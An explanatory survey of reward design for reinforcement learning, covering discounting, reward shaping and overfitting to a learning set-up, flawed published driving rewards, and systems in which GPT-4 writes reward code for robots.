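# Language Models as Reward Designers for Reinforcement Learning: Expert Effort, Transfer and Natural-Language Alternatives

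## Rewards, policies and the kinds of transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Usually an expert has written the rule that computes this reward by guessing at a formula, training the agent, watching what it does and guessing again. Since about 2023, researchers have given much of this work to large language models, which can turn a sentence such as "open the cabinet door" into a short program that computes a reward. Two questions are how much expert effort this saves and whether the resulting reward is useful with a different robot, simulator or learning algorithm. Both depend on a few standard definitions.

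### The learning problem

At each step the agent observes the *state* of its environment (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the positions of nearby objects) and takes an *action*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *policy*, now usually a neural network, maps the agent's observations to actions, and a *reward function* returns a number for each step. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formal model, the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

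The discount factor is there because the agent maximises the *discounted return*, a sum over the future in which later rewards count for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.98$, a reward fifty steps away counts about 36% as much as the same reward now. The discount factor is easy to forget because it is not part of the reward function, but changing it can change which behaviour is best.

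Learning this way takes an enormous number of steps, so most robot training happens in a *simulator*, a program that computes the physics. Simulators that run on graphics processors can step thousands of copies of an environment at once, as *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes. The default learning algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which adjusts the policy towards higher return while limiting how much each update can change it. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) still calls PPO the de facto choice for robots that train in simulation and then work in the real world.

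### The reward design problem

Someone who wants a robot to open doors does not care about its discounted return. They care whether the doors open. Researchers therefore keep a separate *task metric*, which many papers call a fitness function, and use it to score the policy after training. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, made a search problem out of this separation, and the work on language models has taken it over almost unchanged. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, a system in which GPT-4 writes and revises reward code, look for

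$$R^* = \arg\max_{R} \; F\big(\mathcal{A}_M(R)\big)$$

Here $M$ is the environment without its reward, $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ is the policy that the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ produces when it trains in $M$ on reward $R$, and $F$ is the task metric. The reward designer trains a policy on each candidate reward, scores the policy with $F$, and keeps the reward whose policy scores highest. Testing a single candidate properly requires a whole training run.

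In this formula, a reward function's score depends on the learning algorithm and the environment, so the best reward for one such pair may not be the best for another. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward can perform very differently under the same algorithm when only the algorithm's settings change.

The best reward can also differ from the metric. Singh and colleagues put an agent on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned a number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 to a hungry and thirsty agent and −0.01 to an agent that was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, which the metric ignores. Every reward that beat the best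 purely fitness-based reward penalised thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Copying the metric into the reward would have produced a worse agent by that metric.

A more common reason not to train on the metric is that it tends to be *sparse*, meaning it gives a signal only on success or at rare events. Most of the two-handed manipulation tasks in Ma and colleagues' tests have a yes-or-no metric. In one of the tasks, two robot hands push two blocks, and the metric is 1 if both blocks end up within 0.1 of their goals, 0.5 if only the left one does, and 0 otherwise. An untrained policy moves more or less at random. If random movement never produces a success, every rollout (one recorded run of the policy) gets the same score, and the algorithm cannot distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

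*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) shows how soon learning can fail when the reward signals only whether the goal has been reached. In its toy problem, each action flips one bit in a row of bits, and the reward is −1 at every step until the row matches a target. A row of 40 bits has about a trillion possible states, and a standard algorithm of the time could handle at most 13 bits. A standard algorithm also failed to learn to push a box to a spot on a table with a simulated robot arm when trained on a yes-or-no reward.

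Their remedy was to relabel each failed attempt as a successful attempt to push the box to wherever it had ended up, and with this change the arm learned to push almost perfectly. A sparse reward can therefore work, but this method requires a task whose goal can be changed after the attempt, and it does not account for requirements such as "gently".

The older remedy is *reward shaping*, adding intermediate rewards that make the task easier to learn. The result is a *dense* reward, one that gives feedback at most steps. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several simple shaped rewards based on the distance between the box and its target, and none worked, with or without the relabelling. They suggest this is partly because such a reward penalises every push in the wrong direction, which can teach a clumsy agent not to touch the box at all. They conclude that shaping a reward well enough for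 a hard task takes a lot of domain knowledge and may sometimes be little easier than scripting the robot's behaviour directly.

Shaping also changes the objective, so a policy can do well on the added terms and badly on the task. Potential-based shaping terms provably leave the best policy unchanged under certain conditions, but *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, points out that this theorem does not help anyone find a useful term.

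### A box, a mark and five changes

Take, purely as an illustration, a robot arm that must push a box to a mark on a table. A designer might write this reward, with distances in metres:

```python
def reward(gripper, box, mark):
    approach = -0.1 * distance(gripper, box)   # get to the box
    progress = -1.0 * distance(box, mark)      # bring it nearer the mark
    arrival = 10.0 if distance(box, mark) < 0.05 else 0.0
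    return approach + progress + arrival
```

The task metric could be much simpler, such as whether the box is within 5 cm of the mark when the rollout ends. Everything else in the function is there to help the policy learn, and someone had to choose all four numbers. Most of the reward code in this literature is also a weighted sum of terms. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores and improves the individual terms rather than the whole function.

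Real reward code for this task has more detail and more hidden assumptions. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_cube*, from a public library of simulated robot tasks, rewards the gripper for approaching a point 5 mm behind the cube. The code adds a reward for bringing the cube nearer the target, and a term for keeping it at table height, only when the gripper is within 1 cm of that point. On success the code overwrites the total with its maximum, 4. A separate function tests for success by checking that the cube is within 10 cm of the target's centre and still on the table. "Behind the cube" is a fixed direction in the code, which works because this environment always puts the target straight in front of the cube. If the target were moved to the left, the reward would still send the gripper to the old spot.

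Now suppose the illustrative reward works. PPO trains a policy on it in one simulator, and the box arrives at the mark. Then something changes, and it matters a lot what:

- The learning set-up, meaning the algorithm, its settings or the discount factor. Say the gripper starts on the wrong side of the box, touching it. It needs 20 steps, at about 10 cm from the box, to get round, and 20 more to push the box half a metre. Each step of the detour costs 0.01. With $\gamma = 0.98$ and no time limit, the arrival bonus, which the code pays at every step the box stays on the mark, is worth over 200 at the outset, and the detour is a bargain. With $\gamma = 0.8$ the detour costs about 0.05 and everything that follows is worth about 0.01. The agent does best by staying where it is, though not a character of the reward has changed.
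- The dynamics. The box gets heavier, the table gets slippery, or someone bolts a low wall between the box and the mark. The code still runs. With the wall in place, though, the straight-line distance in the progress term favours pressing the box against the wall over taking it round.
- The task. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pull_cube* has nearly the same reward as the pushing version, but with the approach point on the opposite side of the cube. That is a small edit, and the pulling task needs it. Stacking the box on another one would need its height, which the illustrative function never looks at separately.
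- The robot. A four-legged machine has no gripper, so someone must decide which part of its body should approach the box. Even another arm, with a perfectly good gripper, may have a shorter reach or may tip the box over where the first one slid it.
- The step from simulator to physical machine. This brings new dynamics, since simulated friction and motors are never quite right, and it also takes information away. The simulator knows exactly where the box is. On a real table a camera has to estimate it.

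A reward is *domain-specific* if its variables, thresholds or weights make sense only in the setting it was written for. The illustrative function and the ManiSkill code are both domain-specific, as is most reward code, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Reusing a reward, a procedure or a policy

Papers use the word "transfer" for three quite different things, and a success with one of them is weak evidence about the others.

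*Reward transfer* means keeping the reward function and training a new policy on it in the new setting. Much of the research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) aimed to learn rewards that keep working when the dynamics change. The hope, described in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), is that a reward that captures the underlying objective remains useful where a copied policy does not. *OPIRL* (2021) compared the two approaches on simulated robots. Policies that had imitated the expert almost perfectly in the original setting could not even move forward in the changed one, while policies retrained on the learned reward did much better. The comparison slightly favours retraining, because the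 retrained policies practised in the new setting and the copied ones did not. Learned rewards are also not guaranteed to transfer. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) say earlier work had shown that transfer is possible when the demonstrations come from sufficiently different dynamics. Such demonstrations are expensive, so their method chooses which dynamics to collect them in.

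Reusing the *procedure* means keeping the prompts and the search method and having the language model write a new reward. Ma and colleagues did this when they took their prompts from one simulator, Isaac Gym, to another, MuJoCo, and asked for a humanoid that runs. They changed only a formatting tip about which numerical library to use. GPT-4's new reward code led to a forward speed of 7.68, against 5.92 for the official human-written reward. This is a good result for the procedure, but no reward function moved between the simulators. One could hardly have done so, because the prompts allow only variables of the current environment as inputs, and the two simulators present the humanoid's state entirely differently. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* observes that many automated systems likewise replace human trial and error with machine trial and error, and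 start from scratch with each new task.

Reusing the *policy* means keeping the trained network itself, as usually happens when a robot moves from simulation to the real world. Andrychowicz and colleagues put a policy for picking up and placing a box onto a physical arm without further training. It succeeded in two of five trials, because it had learned from exact positions and the camera's estimates were slightly off. After they retrained it in simulation with about 1 cm of random error in its observations, it succeeded in all five. Five trials is a small sample, but the fix is instructive because it left the reward unchanged. A related and very common technique is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's parameters during training so that the policy does not depend on one exact configuration. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* varied the mass and length of the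 robot's parts and the friction and slope of the ground. When a policy works on a real machine without further training, the reward function is used only in the simulator.

### Two routes from language to training

A language model can be used in this process in two main ways. It can write a reward function, or it can serve as a reward model or help to train one. Schoepp and colleagues divide the literature along the same lines.

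With reward code, the language model is given the instruction ("push the box to the mark") and the variables the environment provides, and it writes a program like the one above. The program then runs without the model, thousands of times a second if necessary, and a person can read it and change a weight. However, every part of the instruction has to be expressed as arithmetic over the available variables. If the environment code exposes no variable for a cup, for example, the reward cannot include "without knocking over the cup".

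The other route keeps the requirement in natural language throughout. A *judge*, which is a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes in images or video as well as text), scores a description or recording of what the agent did against the written requirement, or picks which of two rollouts meets it better. Training then uses those verdicts, either directly or through a smaller reward model that learns to predict them. The sentence about the box and the cup mentions no coordinates or gripper, so it can stay the same when the robot changes, but the judge's verdicts may not stay equally accurate. A judge can assess only what its input shows. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot hand that is near a cup but not holding it, which can look much like a hand with a firm grip on it.

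## Writing a reward by hand and testing it under another learning set-up

A designer who writes a reward by hand picks terms and weights, as in the box-pushing example, and then improves them by trial and error. In the course slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox points out that the designer also picks a learning algorithm for testing, and mainly changes the reward when the policy does the wrong thing.

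Nearly everyone who designs rewards seems to refine them by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from two large companies and two US research universities, all of whom had designed a reward in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had used trial and error to refine their latest reward. To judge a reward, 18 watched the trained agent, 15 plotted a performance metric and only two scored example rollouts. When a policy got stuck at an unsatisfactory level, 13 changed the reward and 11 changed the algorithm or its settings. Someone who changes both ends up with a reward and a learning set-up that suit each other, but has little evidence of how the reward would work in another set-up.

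The loop also takes many rounds. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to tune the reward for Lunar Lander, a simple simulation of landing a spacecraft between two flags. The practitioners were given the reward's eight terms and had to set only the weights. Those who worked without special help still adjusted the weights 50 times on average.

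### Five thousand rewards for one grid

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works in one learning set-up works in another, using the grid world of food and water from Singh, Lewis and Barto. As in the original, a thirsty agent cannot eat, and the task metric counts the steps on which the agent is not hungry. In this version, an episode lasts 200 steps, and the food and water are in random corners. Eating removes hunger for one step, and after the agent drinks, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

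A reward is again four numbers, [a, b, c, d]. The agent receives *a* when it is hungry and thirsty, *b* when only hungry, *c* when only thirsty and *d* when neither. The metric, written as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Each number could take one of nine values between −1 and 1. The researchers discarded rewards that plainly favour standing at the water and drinking, which left 5,196 candidates.

They trained ten agents on each candidate with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the return to expect from each action in each state. They then repeated the training with a different discount factor or a different learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates. Each reward's score was the metric added up over all 2,000 training episodes, so both fast learning and good final behaviour raised it. A score of 100,000 equals an average of 50 well-fed steps per episode.

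If some rewards were simply better than others, the rankings would be much the same each time. Booth and colleagues compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They also compared four algorithms, including two neural-network methods not mentioned so far, A2C and DDQN. For this comparison they used a smaller set of 107 rewards because training neural networks takes longer.

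| Rewards compared | What changed | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5,196 | discount factor, 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 |
| 5,196 | discount factor, 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5,196 | discount factor, 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 5,196 | learning rate, 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 107 | PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| 107 | PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| 107 | the other four pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

These numbers are very low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.07 means that a reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has only about a 53.5% chance of also beating it at 0.8.

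Some individual rewards worked well in one learning set-up and were useless in another. In a retest with 1,000 training runs each, the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged between 91,000 and 107,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, but between 2,000 and 18,000 at 0.5. A plausible cause is that this reward penalizes the agent 0.05 per step while it is hungry and thirsty but 0.1 while it is only hungry, so drinking doubles the penalty until the agent reaches food. At 0.99, the value of future meals easily outweighs this. At 0.5, a meal four steps away counts for only a sixteenth of its value, and by a rough calculation the agent does better to stay thirsty permanently if the food is more than about three steps from the water.

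Booth and colleagues call a reward like this *overfit*, borrowing the word from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples and fail on new ones. Let a learning context be an algorithm, its settings and an environment, and let $J_D(r)$ be the average task metric of policies trained on reward $r$ in contexts drawn from $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to a narrow set of contexts $D_1$ if there is another reward $r_2$ such that

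$$J_{D_1}(r_1) > J_{D_1}(r_2) \quad \text{but} \quad J_{D}(r_1) < J_{D}(r_2)$$

where $D$ is the wider range. Whether this is a problem depends on what goes into $D$. A team that will only ever train one robot with PPO at one discount factor loses nothing by it. The trouble starts when someone reuses the reward, or uses it to compare algorithms, since the comparison then favours whichever algorithm the designer had at hand while tuning. An automated search is exposed to this too: the objective that Ma and colleagues set for EUREKA contains a single algorithm and a single environment.

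Changing the discount factor changes the problem itself, so some movement in the rankings is expected. But the rankings agreed just as poorly across learning rates and algorithms, which affect only whether training finds the best policy for a given reward, not which policy is best. The 107 rewards in the algorithm comparison are a better test than the full set of 5,196, many of which may be poor, because human experts wrote them and all of them produce the right behaviour, at least in easy layouts. One of these, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], scored 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C over 5,000 episodes, and a retest confirmed a large gap. The researchers point out that these results come from only one small grid world.

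Some rewards did hold up. The best one at 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], and in retests at 0.8 and 0.5 it matched or beat the rewards that had originally come top. It depends only on hunger, not thirst, so it is the task metric on another scale. The plain metric was also the best of the 107 expert rewards for both PPO and A2C. This hints that rewards close to the task survive a change of set-up better. It is far from a rule, though, since at the higher learning rate the same rescaled metric fell to between 46,000 and 61,000, while a different reward reached 69,000 to 84,000.

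### How the discount factor reverses the best behaviour

In the box-pushing example, a lower discount factor made the agent give up on the task. A higher one can spoil a reward too. Suppose a reward pays 0.1 for every step the agent spends near the goal and 1, once, for finishing, which ends the episode. An agent next to the goal can finish now and collect 1, or stay near the goal for ever and collect

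$$0.1 + 0.1\gamma + 0.1\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{0.1}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this comes to 10, so the best policy is never to finish. When $\gamma$ is below 0.9, the best policy is to finish at once. For example, with $\gamma = 0.8$ it comes to 0.5.

This reward can fail even over a finite horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99, eleven steps of loitering are worth more than finishing, and 200 steps are worth about 8.7. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer rollouts or a delayed finish. A designer who tunes this reward at 0.8 sees an agent that finishes promptly and has no reason to suspect a problem, but anyone who reuses the reward at 0.99, a very common setting, gets an agent that hovers instead of finishing.

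Knox distinguishes two discount factors that papers tend to conflate. The problem's discount factor determines how to add up rewards when scoring a policy, while the algorithm's is a setting that people often lower because this makes learning more stable. For tasks that end, Knox advises leaving the score undiscounted and treating the algorithm's discount factor purely as a setting. It also helps to convert the discount factor into seconds. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as it often does in driving simulators, a reward loses 90% of its value after about 2 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9, 23 seconds with 0.99 and nearly 4 minutes with 0.999. At 0.99, an event a minute away therefore has almost no influence on what the agent learns to do.

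### What experts do in an hour

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people, recruited at four US research universities, design rewards for the grid. They call the participants experts, though 17 were PhD students and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Almost all (97%) shaped the reward, although every algorithm on offer could learn from the plain metric.

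Sixteen of the 30 submitted rewards (53%) did not encode the task. To test this without a learning algorithm, the researchers computed the best policy for each reward directly from the rules of the grid. They then checked whether an agent following that policy would eat as often as one following the best policy for the metric. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed, but with food and water in opposite corners only 14 did. More training would not have helped with the other 16, because maximising those rewards did not produce the intended behaviour.

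The study's 68% figure for overfitting means that 15 of 22 participants had tried and abandoned a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. The 22 were those who had tried several rewards and whose final one was valid in at least the easy layouts. A clear win was a lead of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, or four well-fed steps per episode. Counting a loss under any one of the three algorithms makes a positive result more likely, and when the researchers averaged over the algorithms instead, the figure was 11 of 24 (46%). They also left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the test does not establish that the final reward was better in the set-up it came from, which the formal definition of overfitting requires. The test does show that people often abandoned a more widely useful reward than the one they submitted. One participant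 tried a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and then submitted one that scored 1,031.

People who know the theory still write rewards that fail on a four-by-four grid. Most of them (83%) ranked the four states by desirability and then assigned numbers in that order. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, and being both is worst, so it gets −1. Being only hungry (0.3) is better than being only thirsty (−0.35). Each judgement is reasonable by itself, but the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards, and the best policy for this reward is to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. There the agent collects 0.3 on most steps. If it goes for food, it earns 1 per meal, but sooner or later it gets thirsty and has to walk back at −1 per step. In the hardest layout of the small grid, the walk takes nine steps, which cancels the reward from nine meals.

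Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, and mentioning it did not always prevent mistakes. One said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty is a bad idea, because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food. Yet the same person's final reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

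Knox gives an even smaller example. An agent has to reach a goal square quickly, and the designer gives it a reward of 1 for every move towards the goal. The return is then the number of moves towards the goal, which the agent can increase by stepping away and coming back. With a reward of −1 per step until the goal, the undiscounted return is the negative of the time taken, so maximising it minimises the time, as the designer intended.

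### Published rewards for driving

When people write a reward for a toy problem in an hour, their mistakes may come from haste as much as from bad habits, but researchers can't use that excuse for published work. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) reviews the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. It examines ten of them in detail, mostly with help from the papers' authors. It also sets out eight checks for a reward. Failing any of the first five means the reward is flawed, and failing any of the last three is a warning.

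| Sign of trouble | What they found in the driving papers |
|---|---|
| Shaping with no guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged | 13 of 19 shaped the reward; none of the 8 they studied closely offered a guarantee |
| A worse rollout gets a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 rewards gave a drive that ends in a crash a higher return than staying parked |
| The reward tolerates too much risk | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk teenager |
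| Loopholes that a policy can learn | No blatant ones; in a racing game, the car stuck to the centre of the track |
| Outcomes that matter are missing | All 10 lacked at least one, such as passenger comfort or obeying the law |
| The same outcome counts twice | No tally; a collision penalty plus a repair bill would be an example |
| Design by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
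| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

The second check takes a few minutes by hand. The original reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress, plus a little for gaining speed. It deducts 2 points for leaving the lane completely and 0.00002 points for a total wreck. On a one-kilometre route, a car that drives well but crashes halfway gets 501 points, a parked car gets 0, and a successful drive gets 1,003. Success scores highest, which is presumably why rewards like this can train passable drivers. But whenever the algorithm has trouble finding a safe way through, the reward favours driving and crashing over staying parked.

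The third check catches rewards that get this order right. A reward for crossing an intersection charges 0.01 per step, deducts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for reaching the other side. A penalty ten times as large as the prize sounds strict. Waiting until time runs out costs 1 point, a crash halfway gives −10.1 and a crossing gives 0.8. The probability of success $p$ at which driving is exactly as good as waiting satisfies

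$$-1 = 0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p)$$

so $p$ is about 0.83. The reward therefore favours driving over waiting as long as there are more than about five crossings per crash, or one collision every 110 metres. The most cautious of the nine rewards tolerated a collision roughly every kilometre, which is about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17.

These calculations describe hypothetical drives, with assumed speeds and route lengths and no discounting, so they do not show that the trained cars drove this way. One of the nine rewards was also for a video game in which crashes hurt nobody. There is also a good argument for mild penalties. If the penalty for a collision is too large, a policy that still drives badly learns that staying still is safest. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a policy that can already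 drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward reflects how bad a crash really is.

### Tests before and after training

A designer can therefore learn a good deal about a reward before training anything. The basic test is to take a handful of rollouts, some good and some bad in different ways, compute each one's return under the reward and the intended discount factor, and see whether the order is right. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks the rollouts, the returns rank them too, and the coefficient is Kendall's tau between the two rankings. If $P$ pairs come out in the same order and $Q$ in the opposite order, and there are no ties, it equals

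$$\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

Their example is a car whose reward gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The reward orders these three outcomes correctly, so comparing only them would not reveal its flaw. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. With the gamble included, the reward agrees with the human ranking on five of the six pairs, which gives a coefficient of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

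The coefficient seems to help people a lot. In a study using the hungry-thirsty grid, 11 practitioners had to pick the better of two rewards. They chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The set-up was favourable because the "human" ranking of 12 rollouts came from the task metric itself, and on a real task someone would have to produce that ranking. In the Lunar Lander study, participants had to set the reward weights themselves. Rewards from the group that saw the coefficient led to landings on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other group. The size of that gap is very uncertain, since one group had six people and the other five, and the standard errors were nearly 20 percentage points. The coefficient didn't save much work either, as Muslimani and colleagues report an average of 44 adjustments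 with it and 50 without.

A reward that ranks rollouts correctly may still be hard to learn from. The plain task metric ranks them perfectly by definition, yet a policy may learn nothing from it if it is sparse. The only way to find out whether an algorithm can learn from a reward is to train with it, and repeating the training with another algorithm shows whether the reward depends on the first. The experiments of Booth and colleagues suggest varying the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm, with several runs of each, and always scoring the policies by the task metric rather than the reward under test. They needed between three and nine minutes to train one neural-network agent on a small grid. Each extra run takes far longer for a robot in a physics simulator, which is probably the main reason so few people do these tests.

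Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that states the task and one that aids training and is treated as part of the algorithm's settings. Knox suggests plotting the return from each separately during training. If the training return keeps rising while the task return stays flat, the policy is collecting the training reward without getting better at the task. Keeping the two separate also helps anyone who later uses the reward with a different algorithm or discount factor, because they can see which terms describe the task and which were added to help the first policy learn.

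## What people must still supply when a language model writes the reward

Someone who designs a reward by hand also decides what counts as success, finds out which variables the simulator provides, chooses a learning algorithm and watches the trained policy. When a language model writes the reward code, people may still have to supply a task description, the environment's variables, building blocks for the reward, a task metric, the learning settings and feedback on the results. Two systems from 2023 built on GPT-4 needed most of these from an expert. Later systems have tried to do without some of them.

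### A form to fill in and functions to call

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, did not ask GPT-4 to write reward formulas. People had written the formulas beforehand, and the model only had to choose among them and set the numbers. It did this in two steps:

1. GPT-4 reads an instruction, such as a request that a four-legged robot lift its front right paw, and fills in a form describing the motion. The form has blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the heading and the speed, and optional lines for each foot. The prompt also gives some facts about the robot, for example that its torso is about 0.3 m high when it stands on all fours.
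2. A second GPT-4 prompt turns the completed form into calls to ready-made reward functions. One of these sets the target height of a foot. The prompt forbids the model to invent new functions.

Each function controls one or more terms of a fixed sum:

$$R(s,a) = -\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big)$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a target, such as a foot height of 0.1 m, and $r_i$ is the difference between the robot's current value and that target. The function $n_i$ turns the difference into a penalty that is smallest when the difference is zero, and $w_i$ is the term's weight. Yu and colleagues chose default weights that gave the terms about the same magnitude. The language model could change the targets or switch a term off.

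The system passes the reward to a planner instead of training a policy. The planner simulates possible sequences of actions, carries out the first step of the best one, and repeats. A user therefore sees the result at once and can correct it. In one demonstration, four successive instructions got the robot to stand up and moonwalk.

The system solved 90% of 17 simulated tasks, which involved the four-legged robot and an arm with a dexterous hand. A comparison system, in which GPT-4 called ready-made skills such as "walk" instead of writing reward functions, solved 50%. The form contributed to the system's higher success rate. Without it, when told to open a drawer, GPT-4 often wrote a reward for the drawer being open but left out the term that brings the hand to the handle.

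An expert still has to write a new form for each type of robot, along with the reward functions behind it. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the fixed terms make the system more stable but less flexible. For example, it could not produce a reward that changes over time.

### Free-form code from a short description of the environment

In the second system the model writes the formulas itself. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, proceed as follows:

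1. An expert who knows the environment describes it as a few short Python classes. The class for the robot lists its gripper position and joint velocities, the class for a cube lists the cube's position and speed, and a function reports whether the gripper is holding the cube.
2. The prompt combines this description with the instruction, some helper functions and advice on reward design. The advice lists the usual parts of a manipulation reward, such as the distance from gripper to object and a penalty on large actions, and recommends rewarding the task in stages.
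3. Optionally, the system searches a library of verified rewards for the most similar instruction and adds its code as an example.
4. GPT-4 writes a reward function. The system runs the code and returns any error messages for correction, which cut the error rate from 10% to nearly zero.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward. A person can then watch a video of the policy and comment in plain language, and GPT-4 revises the code.

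The generated rewards did about as well as expert-written ones or better on 13 of 17 simulated manipulation tasks, in both final success and learning speed. Six locomotion behaviours that had no expert reward, including a backflip by a one-legged robot, succeeded in 94% to 100% of rollouts. The researchers judged these successes from video.

Human comments helped most when GPT-4's first attempt was already reasonable. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started from a library example. The gain was smaller without the example. The commenter saw only the video and the learning curve, so commenting requires no programming. However, the researchers gave the comments themselves, so it is unclear how well a newcomer would do.

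Library examples could also mislead the model. On a task of turning on a tap, the reward written with an example did worse than the one written without. This may be because the reward written with an example gives credit for turning the handle only while the gripper is holding it, whereas the other gives credit for any turning, including a push from one side.

### The description and the variables

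The task descriptions in these experiments often contain expert knowledge, although they seem like the one input that anybody could provide. The tap instruction in *Text2Reward*, for example, defines when the task is finished, using the simulator's name for the position of a joint. An instruction without such a definition, such as "Push the box to the mark", leaves open how close the box must get and whether it may tip over on the way.

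A language model can help find such gaps. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), the user supplies a brief task description, the observation space as Python code and, optionally, an objective. One model then plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they discuss what people might want from the task and which of those wishes the available variables can measure. The discussion should raise questions the user had not thought of, but the simulated stakeholder's answers are still guesses about what the user wants.

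Reward code also needs named variables. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, calls this a need for a symbolic representation of the environment. Usually the simulator's developers have already supplied one. EUREKA, by Ma and colleagues, automatically extracts the relevant part of the source code, so an expert doesn't have to write classes by hand.

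Source code is not always enough, though. In *Text2Touch* (2025), the environment for a robot hand with touch sensors has more than 70 variables, compared with about ten in the original EUREKA examples. The researchers had to list every variable's name and type in the prompt, which greatly reduced code failures.

With that many variables, choosing which ones the reward should use becomes a separate design problem. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines the *reward observation space* as the variables a reward uses and the operations it performs on them. The paper's system, which uses GPT-4, keeps a table of how often earlier rewards used each variable and how much success is credited to it. The system assigns this credit by dividing each reward's success rate equally among its variables. This is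 crude because a useless variable gets as much credit as the one that made the reward work.

In odd-numbered rounds, GPT-4 chooses different variables, favouring those with high success and little use. In even-numbered rounds, it keeps the variables of the best reward and changes the formulas, if that reward's success rate has passed a threshold. On 20 tasks for two robot hands, this method did better than EUREKA on nine, equally well on five and worse on six. The researchers attribute the six losses to thresholds that were too high. When they reran two of those six tasks with a threshold of 0.1, the method narrowly beat EUREKA on both (0.54 against 0.50, and 1 against 0.96). People therefore no longer have to choose the variables, but they do have to set a suitable threshold.

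Heng and colleagues also point out that different people often write the task description and the success test, and the two may not match. They have a second copy of GPT-4 read the description and the test, then rewrite the description to include the objects, goal states and starting conditions. This step alone improved the results only marginally.

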